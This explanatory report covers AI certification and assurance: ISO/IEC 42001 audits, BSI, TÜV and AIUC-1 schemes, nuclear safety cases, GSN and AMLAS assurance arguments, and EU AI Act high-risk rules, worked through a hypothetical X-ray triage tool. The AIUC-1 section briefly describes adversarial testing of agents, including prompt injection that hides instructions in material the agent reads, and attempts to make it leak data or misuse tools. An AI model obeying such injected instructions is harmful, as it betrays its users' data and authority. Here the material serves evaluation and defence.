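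One control, on verification and validation, requires the organisation to define how it will test its AI systems and what criteria it will apply, but it doesn't specify a score. If the maker's procedure allows it to release any version of the X-ray software that finds at least 80% of collapsed lungs, a version that misses 6% and one that misses 15% would both pass. An auditor could question whether 80% was a sensible criterion given the maker's own risk assessment. But if the maker had justified it and followed its procedure, it could release either version and still fully meet the standard.

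### How the audit works

Certification bodies audit the management system in two stages. In stage 1, auditors check whether the documents are complete, consistent and properly approved, according to StartISO's training guide *Module 5*. They also hold a few interviews, plan what to sample later, and report on whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they check whether people do what the documents require. For example, an auditor might choose one software release, ask for its test results, and check that the person who approved it was authorised to.

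*ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), an online handbook on the standard, describes what happens after the stage 2 audit. A panel that did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. Surveillance audits take place about 12 and 24 months after stage 2. Each covers only part of the management system, but auditors always check performance evaluation, improvement and any changes, and they look closely at AI systems the company has added. A serious incident can trigger an extra audit. The certifier begins a full reassessment at about 33 months so that it can finish before the certificate expires.

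The certification body's auditors work from samples, so a company can earn the certificate without any of them opening the file on a particular product. If the maker had 20 AI products and an auditor picked four at random, the X-ray tool would have a one in five chance of being picked. A good auditor would choose riskier products more often. Even if she picked the X-ray tool, she would normally read the maker's test results rather than run the software on new scans.

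Bodies that certify management systems of any kind have to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the standard sets competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. An auditor with a background in information security may know how to test access controls but not how to judge whether a training dataset suits its purpose.

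ISO/IEC 42006 also restricts what certifiers can sell. A certifier may not provide its ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or act as their external data protection officer. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces this rule in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to examine certifiers. Without the rule, an auditor might have to criticise procedures that her colleagues had written.

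These requirements make it more likely that the certifier has judged the management system competently and fairly, but the audit still doesn't test the product. Some certificate holders blur the distinction. The BSI webinar quotes Umony, a company that sells to banks, on the value of being able to tell them "it's safe to let this system review your data". Another client, Tonic Easy Medical, took its certificate to mean that "physicians can trust the system" to give reliable and accurate guidance. The certificate is evidence that a company has a process for pursuing reliability, but showing that a given product is reliable requires test results, which the certificate does not contain.

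### Schemes that test models and products

Some voluntary schemes do examine the product. In its AI Performance service, BSI takes a client's model, dataset and reported performance figures, then runs tests to check the figures. The service covers tasks such as image classification and biometric identification, and measures bias and robustness as well as accuracy. BSI issues a confirmation letter and a report. The first client was DeepEyeVision, a Japanese company developing software to detect eye disease in images of the retina.

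The client supplies the data, so the figures apply to those images and may not hold for others. BSI also lets clients submit a file of predictions instead of the model, according to Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati. From that file, BSI can check whether the client calculated its miss rate correctly, but it cannot confirm that the model produced the predictions. Anyone who relies on the letter should ask whether the client sent the model or only a file of predictions.

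*BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported a wider range of schemes on 16 October. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes the scheme for language models, which uses defined criteria and realistic tasks to test a model that the client has adapted for its own purposes. The choice of criteria probably matters more here than for the X-ray tool, because a scan either shows a collapsed lung or it doesn't. A chatbot can answer a patient's question in many acceptable ways, so somebody has to decide which answers count as failures.

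The product risk management scheme assesses how a company identifies and controls the risks of an AI product against recognised risk frameworks. It is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 because it concerns a product, but it still doesn't test how well the product performs. An assessor could confirm that the maker of the X-ray tool had identified missed cases as a hazard and added a second look, without measuring how many cases the second look catches.

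BSI labels both schemes as assessments, but its labels are a poor guide to what a client receives. Its list of services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts "Get Certified" above the older AI Performance service, which gives the client a letter and a report.

The TÜV organisations will certify AI systems in particular uses from 2027, after trials with a software company, a German police force and a provider of advice on nursing care. Clients can choose each of three modules separately: AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. The amount of evidence depends on the use and its risk. A buyer will therefore need to find out which modules a certified system has passed.

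### AIUC-1 and AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or making purchases. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent with hostile scenarios, which number in the thousands according to Schellman (2026). In some, the tester tries to make the agent leak data or use a tool without authorisation. In others, the tester hides instructions in material that the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC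 authorised as an auditor, then collects evidence for a full audit and writes the report, but AIUC issues the certificate. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, states on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these tests give a buyer evidence of how a particular agent behaves under attack. The main doubts concern scope and incentives. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies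 they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. That incentive is real but covers only harms that lead to insurance claims. A customer who follows an agent's bad advice and never learns it was bad will not file a claim. AIUC's practice of helping clients close gaps before it judges them is also questionable, and ISO/IEC 42006 would probably forbid it if AIUC were certifying management systems.

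Zeltser still considers the report useful evidence and advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society, so a buyer needs to see what AIUC tested.

### Tests that developers run themselves

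MISSION KI is for AI systems that fall below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold and face few legal requirements. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), an announcement by VDE, one of the German organisations that developed MISSION KI, describes six quality dimensions covering principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and reliability. The provider first analyses what needs protecting in the intended use to determine which requirements matter most. A music recommender and a tool that sorts job enquiries would have different priorities. The provider then works through the tests and produces a report showing how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

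AI Verify, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, combines software tests with a checklist of the developer's processes. The original toolkit tests conventional prediction models for fairness, robustness and explainability, and a companion tool called Moonshot tests language models. Developers can run the tests on their own computers, so they do not have to give an outsider their model or confidential data. They receive a report, but AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is free of risk or bias.

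Unlike a certificate, a report of this kind gives results without necessarily judging whether they are good enough, and here the developer does the testing. Outside bodies can also write reports, as BSI does. For a reader with technical knowledge, such a report may be more useful than a certificate, because it could show that a tool works well on one make of scanner and badly on another.

A self-declared label is weaker than either. Any company can describe itself as "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" without an audit. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) cites research in which 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. Some of these organisations may later seek certification, but until they do, customers have only their word. Self-assessment can still help a developer find its own weaknesses, and it may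 be enough assurance for a low-risk product.

### Nuclear sites, where no certificate is enough

Under UK nuclear regulation, the operator of a licensed site has to argue in a safety case that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges that argument rather than relying on a certificate for an AI component. For computer systems, the argument has two parts, or "legs". In one, the operator shows "production excellence", meaning that the developers worked to a high standard from the first specification to the finished system. In the other, called "independent confidence building measures", separate assessors examine whether the system is fit for its purpose.

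In their study for ONR, Adelard find that AI weakens both legs, production excellence and independent assessment. Developers usually demonstrate production excellence by following accepted standards, which help them find and remove faults at each stage. But good practice in AI is still unsettled, and any description of it may soon be out of date. Even perfect compliance would achieve less than it does for ordinary software, because it would not make a trained model's behaviour traceable to its design. Independent assessors can analyse the code that runs the model and prove that certain errors will not occur, but they can often only test the model itself.

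Adelard conclude that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications, but they don't think this rules out AI on nuclear sites. The operator can argue that the plant tolerates the component's failures or that people or other equipment will detect them in time, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. For example, a robot that makes occasional mistakes could reduce overall risk if it keeps workers out of a dangerous area.

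The study also shows that much of the method does not exist yet. Adelard recommend research to agree on a set of principles, turn them into claims, and find out whether AI vendors' evidence can support those claims. They want the industry to try the resulting framework on systems with at most "limited control" before fully autonomous ones.

The advantage of ONR's approach is that an operator cannot rely on a supplier's certificate alone. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might contribute to the production excellence leg, but the operator would still have to explain why the component is acceptable in that plant. The disadvantage is cost, because each operator has to build its own argument and the regulator needs staff who can find the flaws in it. That would be hard to arrange for thousands of hospitals buying hundreds of AI products.

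### Choosing for the X-ray tool

Because the X-ray tool is a medical device, the law settles much of the choice. Its maker needs a notified body's certificate to sell it in the EU and the FDA's permission to sell it in the US. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may support those applications, because a working management system produces records of training data, tests and changes that reviewers are likely to request. It cannot replace either approval, because it covers the organisation, whereas reviewers must judge the product and its intended purpose. EN 18286, a European standard for quality management under the AI Act, is closer to what EU law requires of a maker.

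MISSION KI is unsuitable because the tool is not low-risk, and AIUC-1 was not written for software that only flags scans. BSI's AI Performance service would be more useful, particularly if the test used scans from the hospital that plans to buy the tool. But it would test only the software, while the 0.5% ceiling applies to the software and the radiologist together.

The hospital could seek its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since the standard also covers organisations that use AI. But even if the maker and the hospital were both certified, nobody may have measured how many patients both checks miss. Suppose an update raised the software's miss rate from 6% to 9%. If the maker had followed its own release procedure, both certificates could remain valid. But to keep the joint miss rate within the ceiling, the radiologist could now miss at most about 5.6% of the cases that the software misses,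 down from 8.3%. The maker and the hospital would need a reading trial with the new version to find out whether she stays within that limit.

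## Building the assurance case

A test result alone isn't enough reason to accept a system. Suppose the X-ray software misses 60 of 1,000 collapsed lungs in a test. Before the hospital can use that number, it needs to know whose scans were tested, what happens to patients whose collapsed lungs are missed, and how many misses it will tolerate. Developers bring the answers together in an assurance case, which an outsider can follow and try to refute.

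### Claims, context and counter-arguments

For the hospital, the top claim could be that fewer than 0.5% of collapsed lungs get past both the software and the second look. The claim needs a context that specifies the software version, the scanners and the patients. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that a safety argument is valid only as long as its context remains true.

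A top claim is usually too broad to support in one step, so it is broken into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. One sub-claim could be that the software misses at most 8% of collapsed lungs, and another that the radiologist misses at most 6% of those that the software misses. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of at most 0.48%, just under the ceiling. The 8% limit leaves some room above the software's measured 6%, but it requires a tighter limit for the radiologist, who could miss up to about 8.3% if the software's limit were 6%.

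Splitting the claim also has a statistical drawback, because the same data can support the top claim but not one of its parts. Suppose the radiologist reads the 60 scans that the software missed, mixed into an ordinary list, and overlooks one. One error in 60 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 7.7%, so the trial fails to support the 6% sub-claim. But only one patient in 1,000 was missed by both checks, and about 950 cases with one miss are enough to support the 0.5% ceiling. The maker could argue for the top claim directly, but if the joint miss rate later rose, it would be harder to tell which check had caused the rise.

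The authors also have to write down their assumptions, which are statements they rely on but don't prove in the case. For the X-ray argument, they might assume that a radiologist is on duty at all hours. A reader can then ask the hospital for its staffing records.

A good assurance case includes the strongest arguments against it. Some are evidence that a claim is false, such as a report from another hospital that its radiologists miss 20% of what the software misses. Others are reasons the evidence may not support the claim, even if it is accurate. For example, radiologists who knew they were in a trial may have read scans more carefully than they would at 4 a.m. If the authors can't answer that objection, they can't rely on the sub-claim about the radiologist. The top claim could still be true, but the hospital would no longer have good grounds for believing it. It helps if somebody other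 than the authors writes the objections, because people who want approval tend to look for evidence in their favour.

### Two ways to write it down

Long safety cases are hard to check as ordinary prose, so engineers often draw them. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are "goals", pieces of evidence are "solutions", and a "strategy" explains how the author has divided a goal. The rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintain. Authors normally draw GSN as boxes and arrows, but indentation can show the same structure:

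```
G1   Goal: fewer than 0.5% of collapsed lungs get past both
     the software and the second look
     C1   Context: this software version, adult patients,
          the hospital's own scanners
     A1   Assumption: a radiologist is on duty at all hours
     S1   Strategy: argue over each check in turn
          G2   Goal: the software misses at most 8%
               Sn1  Solution: test on hidden scans
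          G3   Goal: the radiologist misses at most 6% of
               what the software misses
               Sn2  Solution: reading trial
               CG1  Counter-goal: readers in the trial were
                    more alert than night staff
```

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) covers counter-arguments. *Dialectic Extension*, a manual for a tool that draws GSN diagrams from text files, explains how they work. An author adds a counter-goal or counter-solution that challenges another element, and can mark that element as defeated if the challenge succeeds. The objection then stays in the diagram for later reviewers to see.

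Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer types of element. An argument connects each claim to its evidence or sub-claims and explains why they support it:

```
Claim      The software misses at most 8% of collapsed lungs
           in this hospital
Argument   The test scans came from consecutive patients on the
           same scanners, so the result should carry over
Evidence   60 misses in 1,000 scans of collapsed lungs
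```

*Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, on the British defence ministry's ASEMS Online guidance site, treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques. The choice of notation probably matters less than whether someone has thought about why the evidence supports the claim. CAE makes that reasoning harder to skip. In GSN, an author can attach a solution directly to a goal and leave the reader to work out why it is enough.

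Authors can also start from a pattern, which is a ready-made argument with blanks for a particular system's details. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. For instance, a pattern written for a tool that gives a second opinion might not cover the harm that a delay causes in triage.

### The six stages of AMLAS

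AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) combines argument patterns with instructions for producing the evidence they need. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the original version, developed at the University of York, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers carry out its stages while they build the model, and return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

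| Stage | Input | Activity | Output | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system, with descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which requirements the component must meet | The component's safety requirements | The component meets its requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements and check the translation | Requirements for performance and robustness | The measurable requirements preserve the original intent |
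| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Specify, collect and check the data | Development, internal test and verification data, with a log of decisions | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Requirements, development data and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | A model, a development log and internal test results | The model and the way the team developed it are suitable |
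| 5. Verification | Requirements, the model and verification data | Test the model independently and, where possible, prove some of its properties | Verification results | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | The model and details of the system, its surroundings and the hardware | Record assumptions, check the hardware and software, and test the installed model | A log of assumptions and the results of the checks | The requirements still hold in the working system |

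Verification results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements, while the data and learning stages give readers reasons to trust that claim. In the GSN diagrams, a black square marks where readers need this supporting argument. A team could have flawless training records and still have to reject the model because it failed verification.

### Scoping and safety requirements

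Paterson and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must stop at stop signs. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. The number of signs on the route, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance then determine what the sign detector must do. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames.

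The wording of such requirements matters. If the team calculates the 95% over all frames together, a detector could pass even if it detected 95 signs in every frame and missed another five in every frame. The car would then drive through five junctions without stopping. Requiring 95% for each sign separately would prevent this.

For the X-ray tool, the main task in scoping is to divide the work between the software and the radiologist. Hawkins and colleagues note that scoping must account for human oversight and people's tendency to trust automated output. A typical mistake is to overestimate how many of the software's errors the radiologist will catch, for instance by using her overall miss rate instead of her miss rate on the cases the software misses. Later stages of AMLAS may not correct this, because the method assumes that the system-level safety requirements it receives are right.

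In stage 2, the team translates the requirements into quantities it can measure on a model. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many signs the detector finds, how many false ones it reports and how closely its boxes fit the real signs. Because fewer false alarms can offset more misses in the combined score, 0.90 doesn't by itself show that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect developers to show that any model reaching the threshold also meets the original three requirements. The typical mistake at this stage is to choose a standard metric and skip that demonstration.

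The X-ray tool is simpler, and its maker can keep the two errors apart:

*The software shall flag at least 92% of collapsed lungs, and wrongly flag no more than 15% of other scans, on every type of scanner in the hospital.*

Without the limit on false alarms, software that flagged every scan would pass. The condition about scanners is a robustness requirement, meaning performance must hold up as circumstances vary. Specialists can review the requirement, or the maker can simulate a reading list with the software performing exactly at the limits and check whether patients wait too long.

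### Data and learning

Under AMLAS, the team checks that its data match the conditions of use (relevance), cover the expected variations (completeness), carry correct labels (accuracy), and include enough examples of each kind (balance). The number of variations to cover can grow quickly. The stop-sign example has six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible in practice.

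The example also shows how a team can meet a data requirement without collecting the data it lacks. The dataset had too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs, so the team merged those signs into a single class. This balanced the classes but added no pictures of deer signs. Merging may be harmless if the car responds to all wildlife warnings the same way. But if the maker of the X-ray tool merged small and large collapses, the combined class could hide a shortage of small ones, which are harder to find.

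The maker also has to think about what else appears in its scans. Many archived images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, because a doctor has already treated the patient. A model could learn to recognise the tube and do badly on new patients, who are the ones who need triage. A data requirement can deal with this:

*Scans of collapsed lungs shall come from every type of scanner in the hospital, and from before any treatment of the collapse.*

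A team that can't collect enough real examples may create artificial ones, as the stop-sign team did for heavy rain. It then needs evidence that the artificial rain affects the detector the same way real rain does.

During the learning stage, developers train many candidate models and compare them on the internal test data. They record why they chose a type of model and its settings. In the stop-sign example, the team saves time by starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the scenes are similar. Someone will need to question that reasoning later, because a truck's camera is usually higher than a car's.

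Developers often mistake luck for quality at this stage. Suppose 20 candidate models each miss 6% of collapsed lungs, but make their errors on different scans. If the developers test them all on the same 200 collapsed lungs, the model with the best score will typically appear to miss only about 3%. Selecting a model by its score on an internal test makes that score too optimistic, even when the developers are honest.

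### Why the verification data stay hidden

Testing the model on scans that played no part in choosing it corrects this optimism, so independent testers collect the verification data and keep them from the developers. Secrecy also prevents developers from training the model to pass the particular scans in the test. If they saw that it had missed a small collapse behind a collarbone, they could train it until it found that one, but it might still miss the next one like it.

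For the same reason, the testers should say as little as possible about the individual failures they find. Telling the developers that the model does badly on portable scanners helps them improve it without revealing which scans it has to get right. Even this information accumulates over several rounds of failure and retraining, so the testers then need new scans.

Suppose the testers run the X-ray software on 1,100 hidden scans of collapsed lungs:

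| Scanner | Collapsed lungs | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Portable | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |
| All | 1,100 | 80 | 7.3% |

The overall miss rate is below 8%, but the software fails the requirement because it misses a fifth of the collapses on portable scans. The maker can return to the data stage and collect more portable scans, or restrict the claim to fixed scanners. If it restricts the claim, it has to change the context in the safety case, and the hospital has to send portable scans straight to a radiologist. The evidence for fixed scanners is good enough, because 60 misses in 1,000 put the true miss rate below about 7.4% at 95% confidence.

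That calculation works only if the 1,000 scans are typical of the hospital's patients. This creates a difficulty with AMLAS, because Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases and to come from people trying to make the model fail. Such data is good for finding weaknesses, but the miss rate on it is a poor guide to the miss rate among ordinary patients. The maker of the X-ray tool needs to test on both typical and difficult cases, and a common mistake is to report the result of one test as if it were the other.

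Mathematical proof can supplement testing. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can prove that fog below a certain density will not change the model's answer on any image in the verification set. In their illustration, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on the tool's scale, but the team still has to work out how thick a real fog that level represents. The proof doesn't cover images outside the set, and such proof methods can't yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

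### Deployment

A model that passed verification can perform worse once installed. The car's small computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The stop-sign team therefore repeats its verification tests on the car's hardware.

The hospital needs a similar check. Suppose its image archive compresses scans before the software receives them. The testers send the 1,000 fixed-scanner images through the hospital's own system, and the software now misses 75 instead of 60. The measured miss rate of 7.5% is still under the limit, but the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 9%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that the deployed system meets the limit. If the hospital switches off the compression and gets 60 misses again, it can make the claim again.

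Deployment faults typically come from an unrecorded assumption, such as that input images will be uncompressed. The 2021 AMLAS guidance started the deployment stage with integrating the model into the system, but the 2025 version has the team first record its assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs. A developer who claims to have followed AMLAS should therefore say which version they used.

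Paterson and colleagues also want developers to plan for monitoring during use. The X-ray software can't report its own misses, but the hospital can watch the share of scans the software flags, which would be about 14% with the false-alarm rate assumed earlier. A sudden fall to 10% would be a good reason to check whether the software was missing more patients, though it wouldn't prove that it was. Other monitoring checks whether the original requirements still make sense, for instance after the hospital has changed how it treats small collapses. Developers need to keep updating the assurance case as monitoring turns up changes like these.

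### From the component to the whole system

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, while York's companion method, SACE, covers the system around it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this claim into one about the conditions the system was designed for and one about what happens outside them.

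Developers begin by describing those conditions in enough detail to include whatever could affect safety. The description for an office robot might mention walls, but the robot's laser sensor may not detect a glass wall, so the description also has to give the material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the category "people" is too broad, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But every extra detail multiplies the number of combinations the team has to analyse.

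The team then looks for hazardous scenarios, which combine a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. The team works out how the system must operate to avoid harm, turns that into requirements for each part of the design, and checks whether the design has introduced new failures. If a part is a trained model, the team applies AMLAS to it and adds the results to the argument for the whole system.

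SACE also has a separate stage for operation outside the intended conditions. Developers have to show that the system can recognise when it is leaving those conditions, that the transition is safe, and that there is a strategy for keeping risk low afterwards. The same questions are useful for the X-ray tool, even though it is barely autonomous because a radiologist reads every scan. Now that the maker has excluded portable scanners, the software has to recognise a portable scan, perhaps from information in the image file, and pass it to a radiologist without suggesting that it found nothing. Using AMLAS alone, the maker might have left that to whoever installed the tool.

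The method's top claim covers the system's entire life, but its activities end before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues also assume someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", so developers still have to choose among the rules for accepting residual risk.

*The BIG Argument*, from the University of York, combines AMLAS and SACE with PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance), a method for arguing about ethics. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The combined argument covers safety alongside other ethical issues, and York intends it for both general-purpose models and single-task systems.

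An ethical argument could change the decision about portable scanners. Excluding them is the easiest way to repair the safety case, since it removes the scans on which the software does worst. But staff often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the sickest patients would lose faster triage. Even if the claim about the software would still be true, the hospital might decide that the maker should collect more portable scans instead.

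### AMLAS in use

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a page from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York research centre that publishes the method, links to three case studies. One includes a complete argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires, organised around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. It shows that a team can take a single system through every stage. However, the space company Craft Prospect applied AMLAS to a simulated mission, so the study can't show how well the argument would apply to real fires and an ageing satellite.

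The second case study is about AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Paterson and colleagues, the hardest parts were the scope and the safety requirements. Clinicians, safety engineers and machine-learning developers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment before anyone could say how the model might contribute to it. What counts as unsafe treatment is a harder question than whether a lung has collapsed, and testing the model would not have answered it.

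The third is SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues, who worked on it independently of York, also found that context and requirements were especially important. Their study is some evidence that people other than the inventors can use AMLAS.

A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer provides the best evidence about deployment because it is already in clinical use. Paterson and colleagues report that use revealed a hazard the designers had not identified. The tool could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed this error. The discovery led the team to revisit its hazard analysis, as the feedback between stages is meant to do, but patients had already begun to depend on the tool.

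The method has also reached defence companies. In an April conference talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026) described how the assurance of naval camera systems could follow AMLAS and become stricter as human supervision decreases. Paterson and colleagues list published applications in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace. They list none in nuclear decommissioning, although nuclear operators have long experience with safety cases.

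None of these examples shows that systems developed with AMLAS cause less harm. Showing that would require comparing them with similar systems developed without it. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well the method works, and they say some basic questions remain open, including how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

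### Whether it is the only method

The York centre calls AMLAS "the world's first methodology" for supporting safer deployment of autonomous technologies that contain machine learning. Paterson and colleagues say, more precisely, that they know of no earlier work that covers the whole machine-learning life cycle, applies in any industry and explains how to build a safety case from the results. They acknowledge earlier argument templates by Dong, Burton and Bloomfield, each with colleagues, but say these didn't explain how to connect development work to the argument.

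The claim that AMLAS came first is plausible, but developers have other options. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) also applies across industries and covers autonomous systems with AI and machine learning. It sets objectives without prescribing an argument structure, so it is more like a checklist than a method for building a case. It can be used alongside AMLAS, and an earlier version includes a table matching the two sets of objectives. Developers of autonomous vehicles can also use UL 4600, a standard for safety cases. AMLAS is unusual in how much detail it gives about getting from training data to a safety argument.

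It is also designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stops learning before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Large language models are outside the main scope of the 2025 version. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that systems that keep adapting during use pose "significant certification challenges" in safety functions until people better understand how to assure them.

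### Who judges the finished case

York's documents describe AMLAS as guidance for making an assurance case. No certification body appears to issue certificates against it, so a supplier that called its product "AMLAS certified" would need to explain what that meant. The method also has no pass mark, so makers that set very different limits could all complete its six stages.

A regulator or independent assessor has to judge the assurance case and decide how much doubt is acceptable. Its structure helps them find weak points, such as a radiologist's miss rate estimated from 60 scans, or an assumption about night staffing that nobody has checked. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between what developers can show for autonomous AI systems and what they can show for conventional safety-critical ones. They propose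 extensions to the usual methods and expect that these may partly close the gaps.

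## Certifying a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For many systems, the provider assesses compliance itself. The Act became law in August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the Act's main deadlines and changed how it applies to AI inside regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the assessment procedures for other systems have not changed since 2024.

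### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk, from practices the Act bans to systems it barely regulates. Most assessment concerns the second level, high risk, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party assessment under that law. Many medical devices meet both conditions, including the hypothetical X-ray tool. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and biometrics, and names high-risk uses in each. Lawyers often call systems with these uses stand-alone.

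Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool also sells software that ranks applicants for hospital jobs. The Commission lists sorting CVs as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A program that converted every CV to the same layout might qualify. Ranking software wouldn't, because it profiles people, and the Act never exempts listed systems that do that. The maker also couldn't avoid the rules by selling the scoring and the ranking as two harmless programs, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat such combinations as a single system, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

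A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system anyway. The European Union shortened the registration entry in 2026, but authorities can still ask for those reasons.

The 2026 changes also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that tells a hospital lift where to wait, so that staff reach the wards faster, no longer risks counting as one because it only improves efficiency. It would still count if its failure could endanger somebody, whatever its maker intended. Software that stops the lift doors from closing on a patient does count.

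### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The wording doesn't specify who makes this judgment. The provider makes it first, and for some systems a notified body reviews the result.

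This is close to the ISO 14971 process for medical devices, and like that process it leaves the thresholds to the provider. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Suppose a hospital receives applications from 200 qualified people a year and the ranking software wrongly rejects ten of them, or 5%. A provider that had set its limit at 6% would pass its own test. But if 50 of those people are over 55 and six of the ten rejections fall on them, the software rejects 12% of qualified older applicants and less than 3% of the others. A careful reader could find this difference in the technical file, which must report accuracy for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Employment law may forbid the difference, but the AI Act sets no limit on its size.

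Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker of the X-ray tool can design the software to send every unflagged scan to a radiologist and can explain why the second look matters, but it can't make the hospital hire enough radiologists for the night shift. Its risk file could therefore meet the requirements of Article 9 even if the 0.5% ceiling is exceeded in practice.

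Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system that covers design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and who is accountable for what. The 2026 changes let small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises simplify parts of it.

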